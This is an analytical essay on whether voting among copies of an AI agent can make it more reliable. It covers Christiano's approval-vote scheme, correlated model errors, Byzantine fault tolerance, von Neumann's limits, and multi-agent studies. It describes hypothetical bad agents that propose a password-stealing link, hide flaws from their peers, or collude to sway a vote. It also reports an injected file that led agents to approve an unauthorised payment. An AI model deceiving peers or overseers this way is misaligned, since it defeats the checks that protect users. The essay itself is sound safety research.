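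The programs in the experiment were short, most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and the researchers said that the finding might not extend to other applications. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical work because it multiplied development costs. Language models have since made programs cheap to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same program again.

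### How much error language models share

Language models tend to fail on the same questions, even when they come from different companies. Turkmen and colleagues gave twelve models yes-or-no questions made from a medical exam and fitted their latent-variable model to the errors. The hidden correlation averaged 0.55, and was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On a test of general knowledge, it was about 0.8 between OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 across families. When the models had to say whether film reviews were positive, it averaged 0.90.

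When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one leaderboard, pairs of models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

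How often models give the same wrong answer is a different measure from how often they fail together, but it matters when the most common answer wins. Suppose four voters out of ten are right. If the other six split evenly over three wrong answers, the right answer wins with four votes against two for each of the others. If all six choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses by six votes to four.

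Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when the two models came from different companies and had different architectures. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. As models improve, a group of the best ones may therefore become less diverse.

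Another approach is to vary the instructions given to one model. Nitarach tried this in a mathematics competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The baseline made eight attempts at each problem with the same prompt and took a vote weighted by the model's confidence. It solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with scores ranging from 34 to 42. Three mixtures of prompts, with instructions such as starting with small cases or working backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38 in one run each. These results are evidence against a large gain from varied prompts, but they can't rule out a small one.

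Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already removed the correlation between attempts. The measurements can't support this, because the correlation formula always gives −1/(N − 1) when some of the *N* attempts are right and some are wrong. The formula compares attempts within a single problem, but detecting shared difficulty requires comparing results across problems.

In the most recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

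The models tended to find the same questions easy or hard. All 15 were right on 95 questions. If they had erred independently at their individual rates, all 15 would have been right on only about three, and the majority would have been right on about 98% of all questions. All 15 were wrong on five questions, which would essentially never happen if their errors were independent. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models hadn't received or on a ruling too recent for their training data, and more votes can't supply that missing information.

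On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 guessers each picked at random from four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### When voting still helps

Manrique and colleagues also conclude that majority voting doesn't help, though this depends on the comparison. Their vote did worse than the best model but beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model's accuracy of 74.6%. Voting is therefore a better choice than picking a model at random, but someone who knows which model is best would do better to use that one, perhaps with a few others of similar quality. Even a carefully chosen group can improve only slightly on the best model. In Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, the best model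 erred on about 17% of questions, and a group of five chosen this way erred on 16.3%.

Voting helps most when errors vary from one attempt to the next and the right answer is still the most common one on nearly every question. Repeated samples from one model can meet that condition when its mistakes are slips in a long calculation, but not when it has learned something false. The average correlation doesn't settle which case applies, so a designer should ask the same voters the same question many times and count the questions on which they are usually wrong. (Even that count describes only the questions that normally turn up, since an attacker can choose one of the bad ones every time.)

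When agents are very reliable, even a tiny amount of shared error causes most of a majority vote's failures. Suppose an agent fails once in a million decisions, and one in a hundred of those failures comes from an input that makes every copy fail. A vote of three then fails about once in a hundred million decisions, compared with three times in a trillion if errors were independent, and adding more copies can't lower the rate further. The vote still makes the system a hundred times more reliable, which may be worth having, but the gain is several thousand times smaller than it would be with independent errors.

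It is hard to measure how rare shared failures are. If a million tests produce none, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

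## How would copies of an agent vote out a bad one?

A plain majority vote would often be useless even if the copies' failures were independent, because three agents who each look for a good action may well choose three different ones. Christiano's construction therefore lets the agents talk first and then approve one another's proposals. He saw this as the only very natural way to amplify reliability and wasn't sure what else to try if every variant failed.

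### The vote on a single decision

The construction has five steps:

1. Draw three agents from the distribution A.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each of them propose an action.
4. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals.
5. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose three agents have to answer a customer who complains about a broken kettle. One proposes a refund and another a replacement, while the third, which has turned against its user, proposes sending the customer a link that steals passwords. If each agent could vote only for its own proposal, there would be a three-way tie. In an approval vote, the two good agents can approve both the refund and the replacement, so each gets at least two approvals and the link gets only one. The bad agent can still decide whether the refund or the replacement wins, but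 both are acceptable answers.

In the code for ALBA, the vote comes just before the step that arranges agents in a tree, where each agent can ask the agents below it smaller questions. Each place in the tree therefore holds a group of three agents instead of one.

Christiano gives only orders of magnitude for the chance of failure, but we can work through his argument with numbers. Suppose each agent is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, and let *q* be the probability that a lone bad agent gets its proposal adopted.

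- If all three agents are good, the action is good too.
- Exactly one agent is bad with probability 3ε(1 − ε)², and the group then fails with probability *q*.
- Two or three agents are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. Christiano treats this case as lost.

The group's total probability of failure is therefore

3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

or about 3εq + 3ε² when ε is small.

| Chance *q* that a lone bad agent wins | Group's failure rate if ε is 1% | Group's failures per million decisions if ε is one in a million |
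|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97% | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.01% | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.32% | 0.3 |
| 1/30 | 0.13% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.000003 |

If the group picked one of the three proposals at random, *q* would be 1/3 and the procedure would not lower the failure rate, because drawing three agents roughly triples the chance of including a bad one, whose proposal would then be picked a third of the time. If *q* is 1/30, the failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.13%, and the earlier answer that depended on ten decisions fails 1.3% of the time instead of 9.6%.

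When failures are very rare, nearly all of the group's failures come from a lone bad agent winning the vote. The vote then divides the failure rate ε by about 1/(3*q*), which is ten if *q* is 1/30, no matter how small ε is. An ordinary majority vote is so powerful because it squares the failure rate, and that requires *q* to be close to zero.

Christiano points out that any real advantage over chance is enough in principle, because a designer can repeat the procedure with groups in place of single agents. Nine agents in three groups of three would reduce a 1% failure rate to about 0.013%, if *q* stayed at 1/30. But a small advantage requires far more agents. If *q* is 0.3, each level of voting removes only about a tenth of the failures, so a tenfold reduction takes more than twenty levels, and twenty levels already use about 3.5 billion agents.

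### How well must the good agents judge?

Christiano hopes good agents can recognise each other, or recognise good actions, better than chance. How much better they need to be depends on the voting rule, because a bad agent can vote strategically.

Suppose the good agents approve every proposal that looks acceptable to them and always approve each other's. The bad agent approves only its own. If it fools both good agents, its proposal gets three approvals and the others get two each, so it wins outright. If it fools just one, all three proposals have two approvals and it wins a third of the time. When it fools each good agent independently with probability *s*, its chance of winning is

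q = s² + (2/3)s(1 − s).

This is below 1/3 only if *s* is below about 0.41. The good agents must therefore catch the bad proposal at least 59% of the time for the group to be as reliable as one agent alone, and about 95% of the time to bring *q* down to 1/30. If they caught it half the time, the group would be slightly less reliable than one agent.

Requiring each agent to approve its own proposal and exactly one other would remove this handicap. If the good agents choose the other one at random, *q* is exactly 1/3, and if they do better than chance, *q* is lower. Christiano offers his proposal as a starting point, so it leaves room for such changes. The main uncertainty is how often a capable agent can hide the harm in its proposal from agents like itself, and only experiments can settle that.

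### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Redundant computing takes the majority answer from several runs, which relies on there being a single correct answer. Agents usually face questions with many acceptable answers. Christiano uses a simple example to show that in that case the reliability problem, as he states it, cannot be solved without a further assumption.

Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy of the agent picks one of the hundred at random, so a single copy gives the bad answer 1% of the time. If the copies with good answers can't agree at all, there may be nothing to distinguish the bad answer from the rest, and then no way of combining the copies can push the error below 1%. Drawing more copies doesn't help, because among ten thousand of them, each answer, including the bad one, will turn up about a hundred times.

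A further assumption is that good agents can reach agreement even when they start with different answers. An agent with answer 12 might look at answer 57, see that it is also fine, and approve it, while neither agent would approve the bad answer. This is harder than an ordinary majority vote because the agents have to evaluate answers they didn't think of. In redundant computing, a circuit can find the majority by comparing outputs without interpreting them.

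### Decisions that depend on a plan

Most useful work takes many decisions. Christiano explains why holding a new vote before each one, the obvious extension, can fail even when every vote goes well.

Suppose a company asks three agents to move its records to a new computer system. One wants to move everything over a weekend, another wants to run both systems side by side for a month, and the third wants to replace the old system one department at a time. All three plans are sound, and the group adopts the first step of the weekend plan. From then on, only the agent that proposed it knows the rest of the plan. If that agent fails on Saturday night, the other two can't carry on, because their plans no longer fit the situation. By choosing that first step, the group has in effect committed itself to a single agent and lost the protection of having three.

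A bad agent could take advantage of this by first proposing an excellent step from an excellent plan and leaving the harmful step for later. If the other two plans are equally good, it has a one in three chance of becoming the agent everyone depends on. With ε at 1%, at least one of the three agents is bad about 3% of the time, so the group commits to a bad agent's plan about 1% of the time, the same as if it had drawn only one agent. The good agents may still recognise and reject the harmful step, but by then they have no plan of their own to put in its place.

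Christiano concludes that the agents must be able to do more than judge single actions. An agent working alone keeps a private state, which includes its plan, its reasons and its sense of what matters next. For any private state one agent could develop, the group must be able to develop a shared version that serves the same purpose, so that any member can continue from it if another fails. He would also accept a weaker arrangement in which only pairs of agents can build a shared state, as long as the third agent can arbitrate if the pair later disagrees.

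In the example, the shared state might be a written migration plan detailed enough for any of the three to finish the job. This seems achievable for work that people already hand over to one another, as doctors do at the end of a shift. It is less clear for work that depends on a hunch or long familiarity with a problem, because an agent may be unable to express these in a form that others can use. A bad agent would also help write the plan, so the others would have to notice any trap it leaves there.

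### Cleverer opponents and lost time

Christiano names another difference from redundant computing, besides the need for agreement. The agents' abilities must be roughly balanced. If the urn contains friendly humans and a few malicious superintelligences, a superintelligence is likely to win a discussion with two humans even when it is wrong. He thinks any scheme would probably need to assume this balance.

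Christiano's scheme has trouble even if the bad agent can never get its own proposal adopted, because that agent can still decide which of the two good agents' proposals wins. A bad agent that is no smarter than the others can do little harm this way, since the good agents can favour the better proposal themselves. A much smarter one can see flaws that the good agents can't, and it can support whichever proposal has one. Christiano says the good agents have no way to reduce the probability of such failures.

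A rough calculation suggests that one such choice does limited damage. If each of two good proposals has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw that only the bad agent can see, letting that agent choose between them raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 1.99%. The danger grows if the agent can do this at every step of a long job, or if it can use the discussion to plant flaws in the proposals before the vote.

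Copies of one trained model probably have similar abilities, which makes the assumption of balance more plausible than the superintelligence example might suggest. But a bad copy may still have more influence than a good one, because it can spend all its effort on misleading the group while the good ones also have a task to do.

The remaining difference concerns time. Running a calculation three times triples the cost but leaves each run as good as before. Agents in a discussion have to defend their proposals and criticise the others, so they have less time to think about the action itself. If an agent with an hour to spare gives half of it to the discussion, the group chooses among three proposals that each had thirty minutes of thought. The vote may therefore produce safer but less capable decisions, and Christiano was unsure whether anything could offset the loss. (Further capability amplification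 might, but it would raise the failure rate again.)

### What readers asked

A reader objected that three identical agents can't usefully check one another. Christiano replied that, by his definition, a benign policy is benign on every input. Reliability amplification therefore helps only if the copies differ, with most of them good on every input and a few of them bad. The definition also implies that a bad agent can mislead the others during the discussion stage but can't turn them against the user, because a benign agent stays benign whatever it is told, though real agents may be less robust.

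Copies of a language model differ from run to run because the model generates text partly at random, but this randomness fits the definition badly. Fixing all the random choices turns the model into a single policy. Suppose each policy goes wrong on any given input with probability one in a thousand, independently from one input to the next. Only about one policy in 22,000 would then get through ten thousand inputs without going wrong, so almost every policy in the urn is bad on some input, even though 999 in a thousand are fine on each particular input. Voting can still help, because a vote on one question only requires that few of the copies fail on that question, which is a weaker condition than the formal statement of the problem sets.

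The reader who asked where random failures would come from thought reliability amplification was only about the chance that an agent stops being corrigible at all. On this reading, corrigibility is a property of the agent's motivation and doesn't depend on the input.

This interpretation makes sense of the proposal, but it led the reader to a dilemma. If some inputs can make an agent incorrigible, some probably do so almost every time, and voting doesn't help against those. But if the agents see only inputs too small to trigger anything, and amplification keeps them corrigible, there is no failure probability left to reduce. About seven years after the post appeared on the Alignment Forum, the forum's contents page for Christiano's sequence still showed this as the only comment on the post, with no reply.

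The same reader asked whether reliability amplification would be unnecessary if methods for improving a model's worst-case behaviour worked perfectly. It presumably would be, if those methods also prevented failures that happen by chance. A method that only made bad inputs rare would leave some chance of failure, which later rounds would multiply.

Ordinary training might also remove some random failures without a separate vote. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan, funded by Christiano, to add overseer failures to a working implementation of iterated amplification and test when the failure rate rises or falls. In the project's first experiment, a tiny model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it. The model plausibly learned the most common answer to each kind of question, which would filter out occasional wrong answers much as a majority vote does. The researcher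 considered this result encouraging but said the experiment yielded few insights, and left alignment research in 2020. The experiment used supervised learning on simple tasks, so it provides little evidence about an overseer that chooses when to do harm.

Randomness in training offers at least one possible way out of the reader's dilemma. Perhaps one training run in a thousand produces a model that has bad motives whatever its input, which would be the all-or-nothing failure that Christiano's definition describes. But three copies of one trained model would all be good or all be bad, so a designer would have to train three models separately to get a useful vote, at about three times the training cost. Those models would probably share training data and methods, so their failures might not be independent either. Randomness in generating text does vary between copies of one model, but it explains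 an occasional bad answer more easily than a lasting change of motive. In his proposal, Christiano doesn't identify a source of failure that would affect a whole agent, regardless of its input, while leaving other copies of the same model unaffected.

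## What if a failing component works against the others?

A broken component can give inconsistent answers, which can be worse than giving a single wrong one. For example, a faulty sensor may report one value to one processor and a different value to another, so that two working processors reach different conclusions. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the component may behave arbitrarily, including by sending conflicting information to different partners. The theory of such faults is the closest that computer science comes to Christiano's copy that turns against its user, and it gives the exact number of good components a group needs.

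### Three generals and one traitor

The name comes from a story told by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals of the Byzantine army have surrounded a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them may be traitors. The problem comes down to one commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, with two requirements:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
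- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If every general has an opinion, the group can run the procedure once per general. All the loyal generals then have the same list of opinions and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

Suppose the messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant knows who is talking to him but can't check what that person claims to have heard from someone else. Then no procedure works for three generals if one may be a traitor:

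1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander.
2. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this to Lieutenant 1.
3. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages either way. He can't tell who the traitor is, so he must attack under the treacherous commander too.
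4. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2 with the orders swapped. He has received an order to retreat, so he must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him.
5. Under the treacherous commander, then, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the first requirement.

More rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep up the pretence for as long as the conversation lasts. (Lamport and colleagues warn their readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, having seen equally plausible proofs of false results, but a rigorous proof exists.)

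In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors. Suppose some procedure let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors. Three generals could then run it among themselves, with each playing the parts of *f* generals. A single traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, so the procedure would succeed. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. The same bound holds even if the generals only need approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

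Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor among them. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones each have two true versions against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same decision. With more traitors, the lieutenants need more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. A single order takes 9 messages among four generals, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten.

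### Trusted counters and signatures

An ordinary majority vote needs fewer components because a trusted counter tallies the votes. Each component sends the counter one answer, so it can't send different answers to different components. If the good components all give the same answer, *f* + 1 of them outvote *f* bad ones, so 2*f* + 1 components are enough.

Christiano's groups of three agents depend on such a counter. An ordinary program can run the vote and show every agent the same transcript of the discussion, so three agents can do what would otherwise take four. But the group's reliability then depends on that program. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five language-model agents that debate a question while another model collects their answers and decides. When the researchers corrupted the deciding model, the system gave a wrong answer to every question it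 had otherwise got right.

Signatures that nobody can forge also remove the need for a fourth general. The lieutenants show each other their signed orders, so a treacherous lieutenant can't invent an order from a loyal commander. If the commander has signed two conflicting orders, each lieutenant sees both and follows a rule fixed in advance, such as to retreat. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on what to do no matter how many traitors there are. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so traitors who outnumber the loyal generals can still outvote them in favour of a bad plan, and everyone will then agree on it.

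### Replicated services

The engineers Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov made this theory practical in 1999 with the protocol Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. The protocol is for replicated services, where several machines run copies of one program, such as a file server, and appear to the user as a single machine. Liskov recounts that it extended a protocol from the 1980s that could handle only crashes.

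One replica proposes an order for the users' requests. The replicas then exchange messages, and each carries out a request once 2*f* + 1 of the 3*f* + 1 replicas have committed to its place in the order. Any two sets of 2*f* + 1 replicas share at least *f* + 1 members, and at least one of those is good, so good replicas can't commit to conflicting orders. If the proposing replica misbehaves, the others replace it. The user accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be good.

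Signatures don't reduce the number of replicas needed here, because a real network can delay messages for an unknown time. The service can't wait for all *n* replicas, since *f* may never answer. But the *f* silent replicas may be working and just slow, while *f* of those that did answer sent false answers. That leaves *n* − 2*f* correct answers, which must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*. If replicas can only crash and never send false answers, 2*f* + 1 are enough.

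All of this assumes that no more than *f* replicas are faulty at once. If each of four replicas has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together in about one month in 1,700. But if they all run the same program, an attacker who finds one bug can take over all four. According to the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems*, independence against a malicious attacker requires different implementations, operating systems, root passwords and administrators. Even that may not be enough. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on the protocol, points out that different developers tend to make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found in their experiment.

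Faults also accumulate, so a service that runs for years will eventually have more than *f* bad replicas if nobody repairs them. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, therefore have the system recover its replicas regularly, even if they show no sign of a fault. The system can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas fail within a short window. A system of agents could similarly use fresh copies for each decision. But restarting a replica doesn't fix the bug that let an attacker in, and a fresh copy of an agent has the same weaknesses as the old one. The fresh copy may also have to work from notes that a bad copy left.

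### Components that can change their minds

Good replicas that run the same deterministic program on the same input produce the same output, but good agents may propose different acceptable answers. A good replica also follows its program whatever a bad one sends it, while a bad language-model agent may persuade a good one to change its answer.

The theory also does not define a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a vote between attack and retreat only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice can be called bad. That is reasonable for two options, but if ten loyal generals favour ten different plans, two traitors can get a terrible eleventh plan adopted by both voting for it.

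Agents are also not very good at following an agreement procedure. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of their starting numbers. No agent cared which number won or was trying to disrupt the group, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of two small models and 15.8% for the smaller. Merely mentioning in the instructions that bad agents might be present reduced the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

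When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four disruptive agents to eight honest ones, valid agreement became even rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on an improper number. Stalling was fairly easy because two thirds of all the agents had to vote to stop. If four of twelve agents held out, the group could decide only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. Without disruptors, an ordinary program could have solved the task in one round by having every agent take the lowest number. Designers should probably leave agreement to ordinary software and use the agents only for judgement.

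### How much damage one bad member does

The damage depends heavily on whether anyone can check the bad member's work. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) arranged seven models in three layers. Each layer read the previous layer's answers, and the last model wrote the reply. On general questions, a judge preferred the system's replies to those of an older GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time. With one deceptive member, this fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using a group.

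The worst result came from a reading test, where one deceptive member out of seven cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The final model couldn't see the text, and each of the others had read only part of it. Without any help, the final model scored 37.9%, so the deceptive member wiped out most of the group's improvement. One in seven is well within the limit of a third, but that limit assumes every member can do the whole job. In this test, no other member could replace or check a missing part.

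Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found a similar pattern when they put one faulty agent into each of six systems with two to five agents. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, 10.5% in groups of equals, and 5.5% in hierarchies. They attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several attempts at the same task. In the chains, the faulty agent was the programmer, and there was no competing version of its work. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

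### Does discussion protect the good members?

Christiano has the agents talk before they vote, so it matters whether talking helps the good agents or the bad one. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder problem, in which some agents had read a false passage but none meant to deceive. It compared debates among three agents with a majority vote of three independent answers.

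With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points. The misinformed agent's answer spread because the agent disagreed with the others more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. It also had more influence when it spoke last. Warning the agents in one sentence that their extra information might be unreliable recovered some of the losses and did no measurable harm when the information was true.

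Becker and colleagues selected especially misleading passages, so the losses are probably larger than usual. Their questions also had fixed answers, which can be counted without discussion. For such questions, it seems better to record each agent's answer before the agents hear from each other. Christiano's agents need to talk because their proposals may all differ, and the experiment didn't test that case.

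Deliberate opponents had mixed success against the groups of five in Liu and colleagues' tests. The table shows the share of the group's correct answers that became wrong under attack.

| Model | Bad members out of five | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2, colluding | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3, colluding | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3, each with its own wrong answer | 11.3% |
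| GPT-5 | 3, colluding | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3, colluding | 3.3% |

Three colluders would win a majority vote among five agents, yet they usually failed here. The deciding model read the agents' reasons and evidence as well as their answers, so it could side with a minority. Being able to do so may have hurt it when there was only one bad member. A majority vote would still have been right whenever three of the other four agents agreed on the right answer. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since the agents' replies are partly random. The newer models did much better, but they were tested on few questions. Judging by the percentages, GPT-6 Astra's group lost two right answers out of 61.

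Honest agents mostly kept their positions. Across these tests, at most 3.26% of those that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. They were less firm in an office task where the attack came from text planted in a shared file. Two of the five agents at first recommended an unauthorised payment. After the discussion all five recommended it, and the system made the payment. A single agent that read the same file didn't pay.

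### Which guarantees carry over

The guarantees about communication apply to agents almost unchanged, because ordinary software can enforce them. A program can show every agent the same transcript, give each agent one vote and prevent any agent from impersonating another. The limit on the number of bad members is harder to justify, because copies of one model resemble replicas that all run the same program, so an input that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all.

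*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts older algorithms that let a network reach agreement despite faulty members. Each agent judges for itself how much confidence to place in the answers it receives, since a bad agent could lie about its own confidence. The pattern of who talks to whom limits any one member's influence. The mathematics covers the network, but no theorem guarantees that a good agent will recognise a persuasive wrong answer. Whether it will is still an empirical question, and also depends on the bad agent not being much cleverer than the rest.

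In Christiano's scheme, this uncertainty is the probability *q* that a lone bad agent makes the group fail, which classical fault tolerance takes to be zero. Liu and colleagues' figure for one bad GPT-4o agent in five suggests a *q* of about 0.15. If each agent is bad with a small probability ε, a group of five contains one bad agent with probability about 5ε and fails with probability about 0.74ε. Five agents would be only slightly more reliable than one. If a lone bad agent among five copies of GPT-6 Astra succeeds no more often than three colluders did, the group would fail at most about a sixth as often as a single agent. That estimate rests on two lost answers. It also comes from questions with a definite right answer, which are easier to defend against a bad agent than a choice among many acceptable plans.

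## How low must the starting failure rate be, and what does the gain cost?

A group of agents that fails half as often as a single agent may still fail too often. Christiano's plan alternates votes with capability amplification, and one round of capability amplification can multiply the failure rate by ten. Whether the votes can offset this increase depends on how reliable the agents are at the start, how accurate the vote is, and how much it reduces capability. The oldest results on the limits of voting come from the design of early computers.

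### When the voter can err too

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), animal brains gave him hope because they carry out long chains of computation with noisy components. His basic method was to run three copies of a calculation and send their results to a component that outputs the majority result. But this component can also fail, so it sometimes outputs the opposite.

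Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ε and the voter errs with probability η, all independently. The majority of the copies is wrong with probability M = 3ε² − 2ε³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, which has probability (1 − η)M, or if the majority is right and the voter errs, which has probability η(1 − M). Together these give a new error rate of

ε′ = η + (1 − 2η)(3ε² − 2ε³).

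The designer can repeat this by making three copies of the whole arrangement and voting on their outputs. If the copies start with an error rate of 10% and each voter errs 1% of the time, the error rate drops to 3.7%, then 1.4%, then 1.06%, and settles at about 1.03%. Better copies don't lower that limit, because the machine can't be more reliable than the component that produces its output, which here is the last voter. If the copies erred only 0.1% of the time, one vote would raise the error rate tenfold, to about 1%.

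Von Neumann solved for the floor by setting ε′ equal to ε, which gives

½ × (1 − √((1 − 6η)/(1 − 2η))),

or roughly η + 3η² when η is small.

| Voter's error rate η | Error rate after many rounds of voting |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1003% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% (one in six) or more | 50% |

To see where one in six comes from, suppose the copies are slightly better than a coin toss, with an error rate of ½ − x. A perfect vote of three increases the advantage x to about 1.5x, and a voter that errs with probability η then multiplies it by 1 − 2η. The result is larger than x only if 1.5 × (1 − 2η) > 1, or η < 1/6. Copies with a larger advantage gain proportionally less from a vote, so when η is 1/6 or more, voting doesn't increase the advantage even if the copies are better.

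*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) credits Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that one in six is the exact limit on the failure rate of noisy three-input components, whatever function they compute. The proof covers formulas, which are circuits where each component sends its output to only one other. Evans and Schulman extended the result to any odd number of inputs. By their formula, the limit rises to 23.3% with five inputs and 43.8% with 101. A vote over more inputs can therefore tolerate a less reliable voter, but the output still fails at least as often as the voter does.

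### A stricter limit for useful work

Voting on three copies of a result only preserves it. A computer also has to combine different results, and a component with three different inputs may give a wrong output if any of them is wrong. Its output then has an error rate of up to η + 3ε. Von Neumann alternated such steps with votes and found that the votes could correct the added errors only if η was below 0.73%, about 23 times stricter than the limit of one in six for voting alone. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) calls the limit for voting alone the denoising threshold and the limit for useful work the computation threshold.

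Christiano's plan has the same structure, with capability amplification in place of computation. If a combined answer depends on ten decisions, the vote must reduce failures more than tenfold to make up for it. In a vote of three agents, the probability *q* that a lone bad agent wins would therefore have to be below 1/30. (Von Neumann pointed out that his 0.73% limit could be relaxed by voting several times at each step, and the same is true here.)

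Von Neumann's construction roughly triples the number of components for every step in the calculation. He worked out that 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. Christiano's plan uses distillation to avoid this growth.

Von Neumann also found a way around the floor by sending each yes-or-no message along a bundle of wires and never reducing it to a single signal. If at least 93% of the wires carried a signal, the message was a yes, and if at most 7% did, it was a no. Anything in between counted as a malfunction. After each computing step, further components pushed the share of wires carrying a signal back towards 0% or 100%, and shuffling the wires kept their errors from becoming correlated. With components that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of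 10,000 malfunctions in two or three operations out of ten billion.

He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time. The method also leaves the answer spread over thousands of wires. To take a single action, such as sending a payment, the machine needs a component that reads the bundle, and the machine's error rate can't be lower than that component's.

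### Where a group of agents has its floor

In Christiano's scheme an ordinary program counts the votes, so η can be extremely small, which is an advantage over von Neumann's machines. But the program counts judgements made by fallible agents. A lone bad agent that fools the others causes a failure with probability about 3ε*q*. This probability shrinks with ε, so it limits how much each vote helps but doesn't set a floor on the failure rate. A floor appears when some step fails at a fixed rate, however good the agents before it are. For example, if one model reads all the proposals and writes the final reply, the system can't be more reliable than that model.

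Distillation is another such step. Suppose a group of agents almost never fails, but the model trained to imitate it makes one harmful decision in ten thousand because the training was imperfect. The model's users face that failure rate unless they run several copies and take another vote, which is slower. Christiano accepts this limit and a similar one set by the human.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. Von Neumann called his own version of this assumption unrealistic, since failure rates may differ between components and may depend on a component's inputs, history and surroundings.

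### Trading capability for reliability

Voting also reduces capability, since discussion takes time away from the task. In Christiano's description, one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and reduces capability by Δ, while one round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and increases capability by Δ′.

Suppose a designer uses *r* rounds of reliability amplification and *c* rounds of capability amplification.

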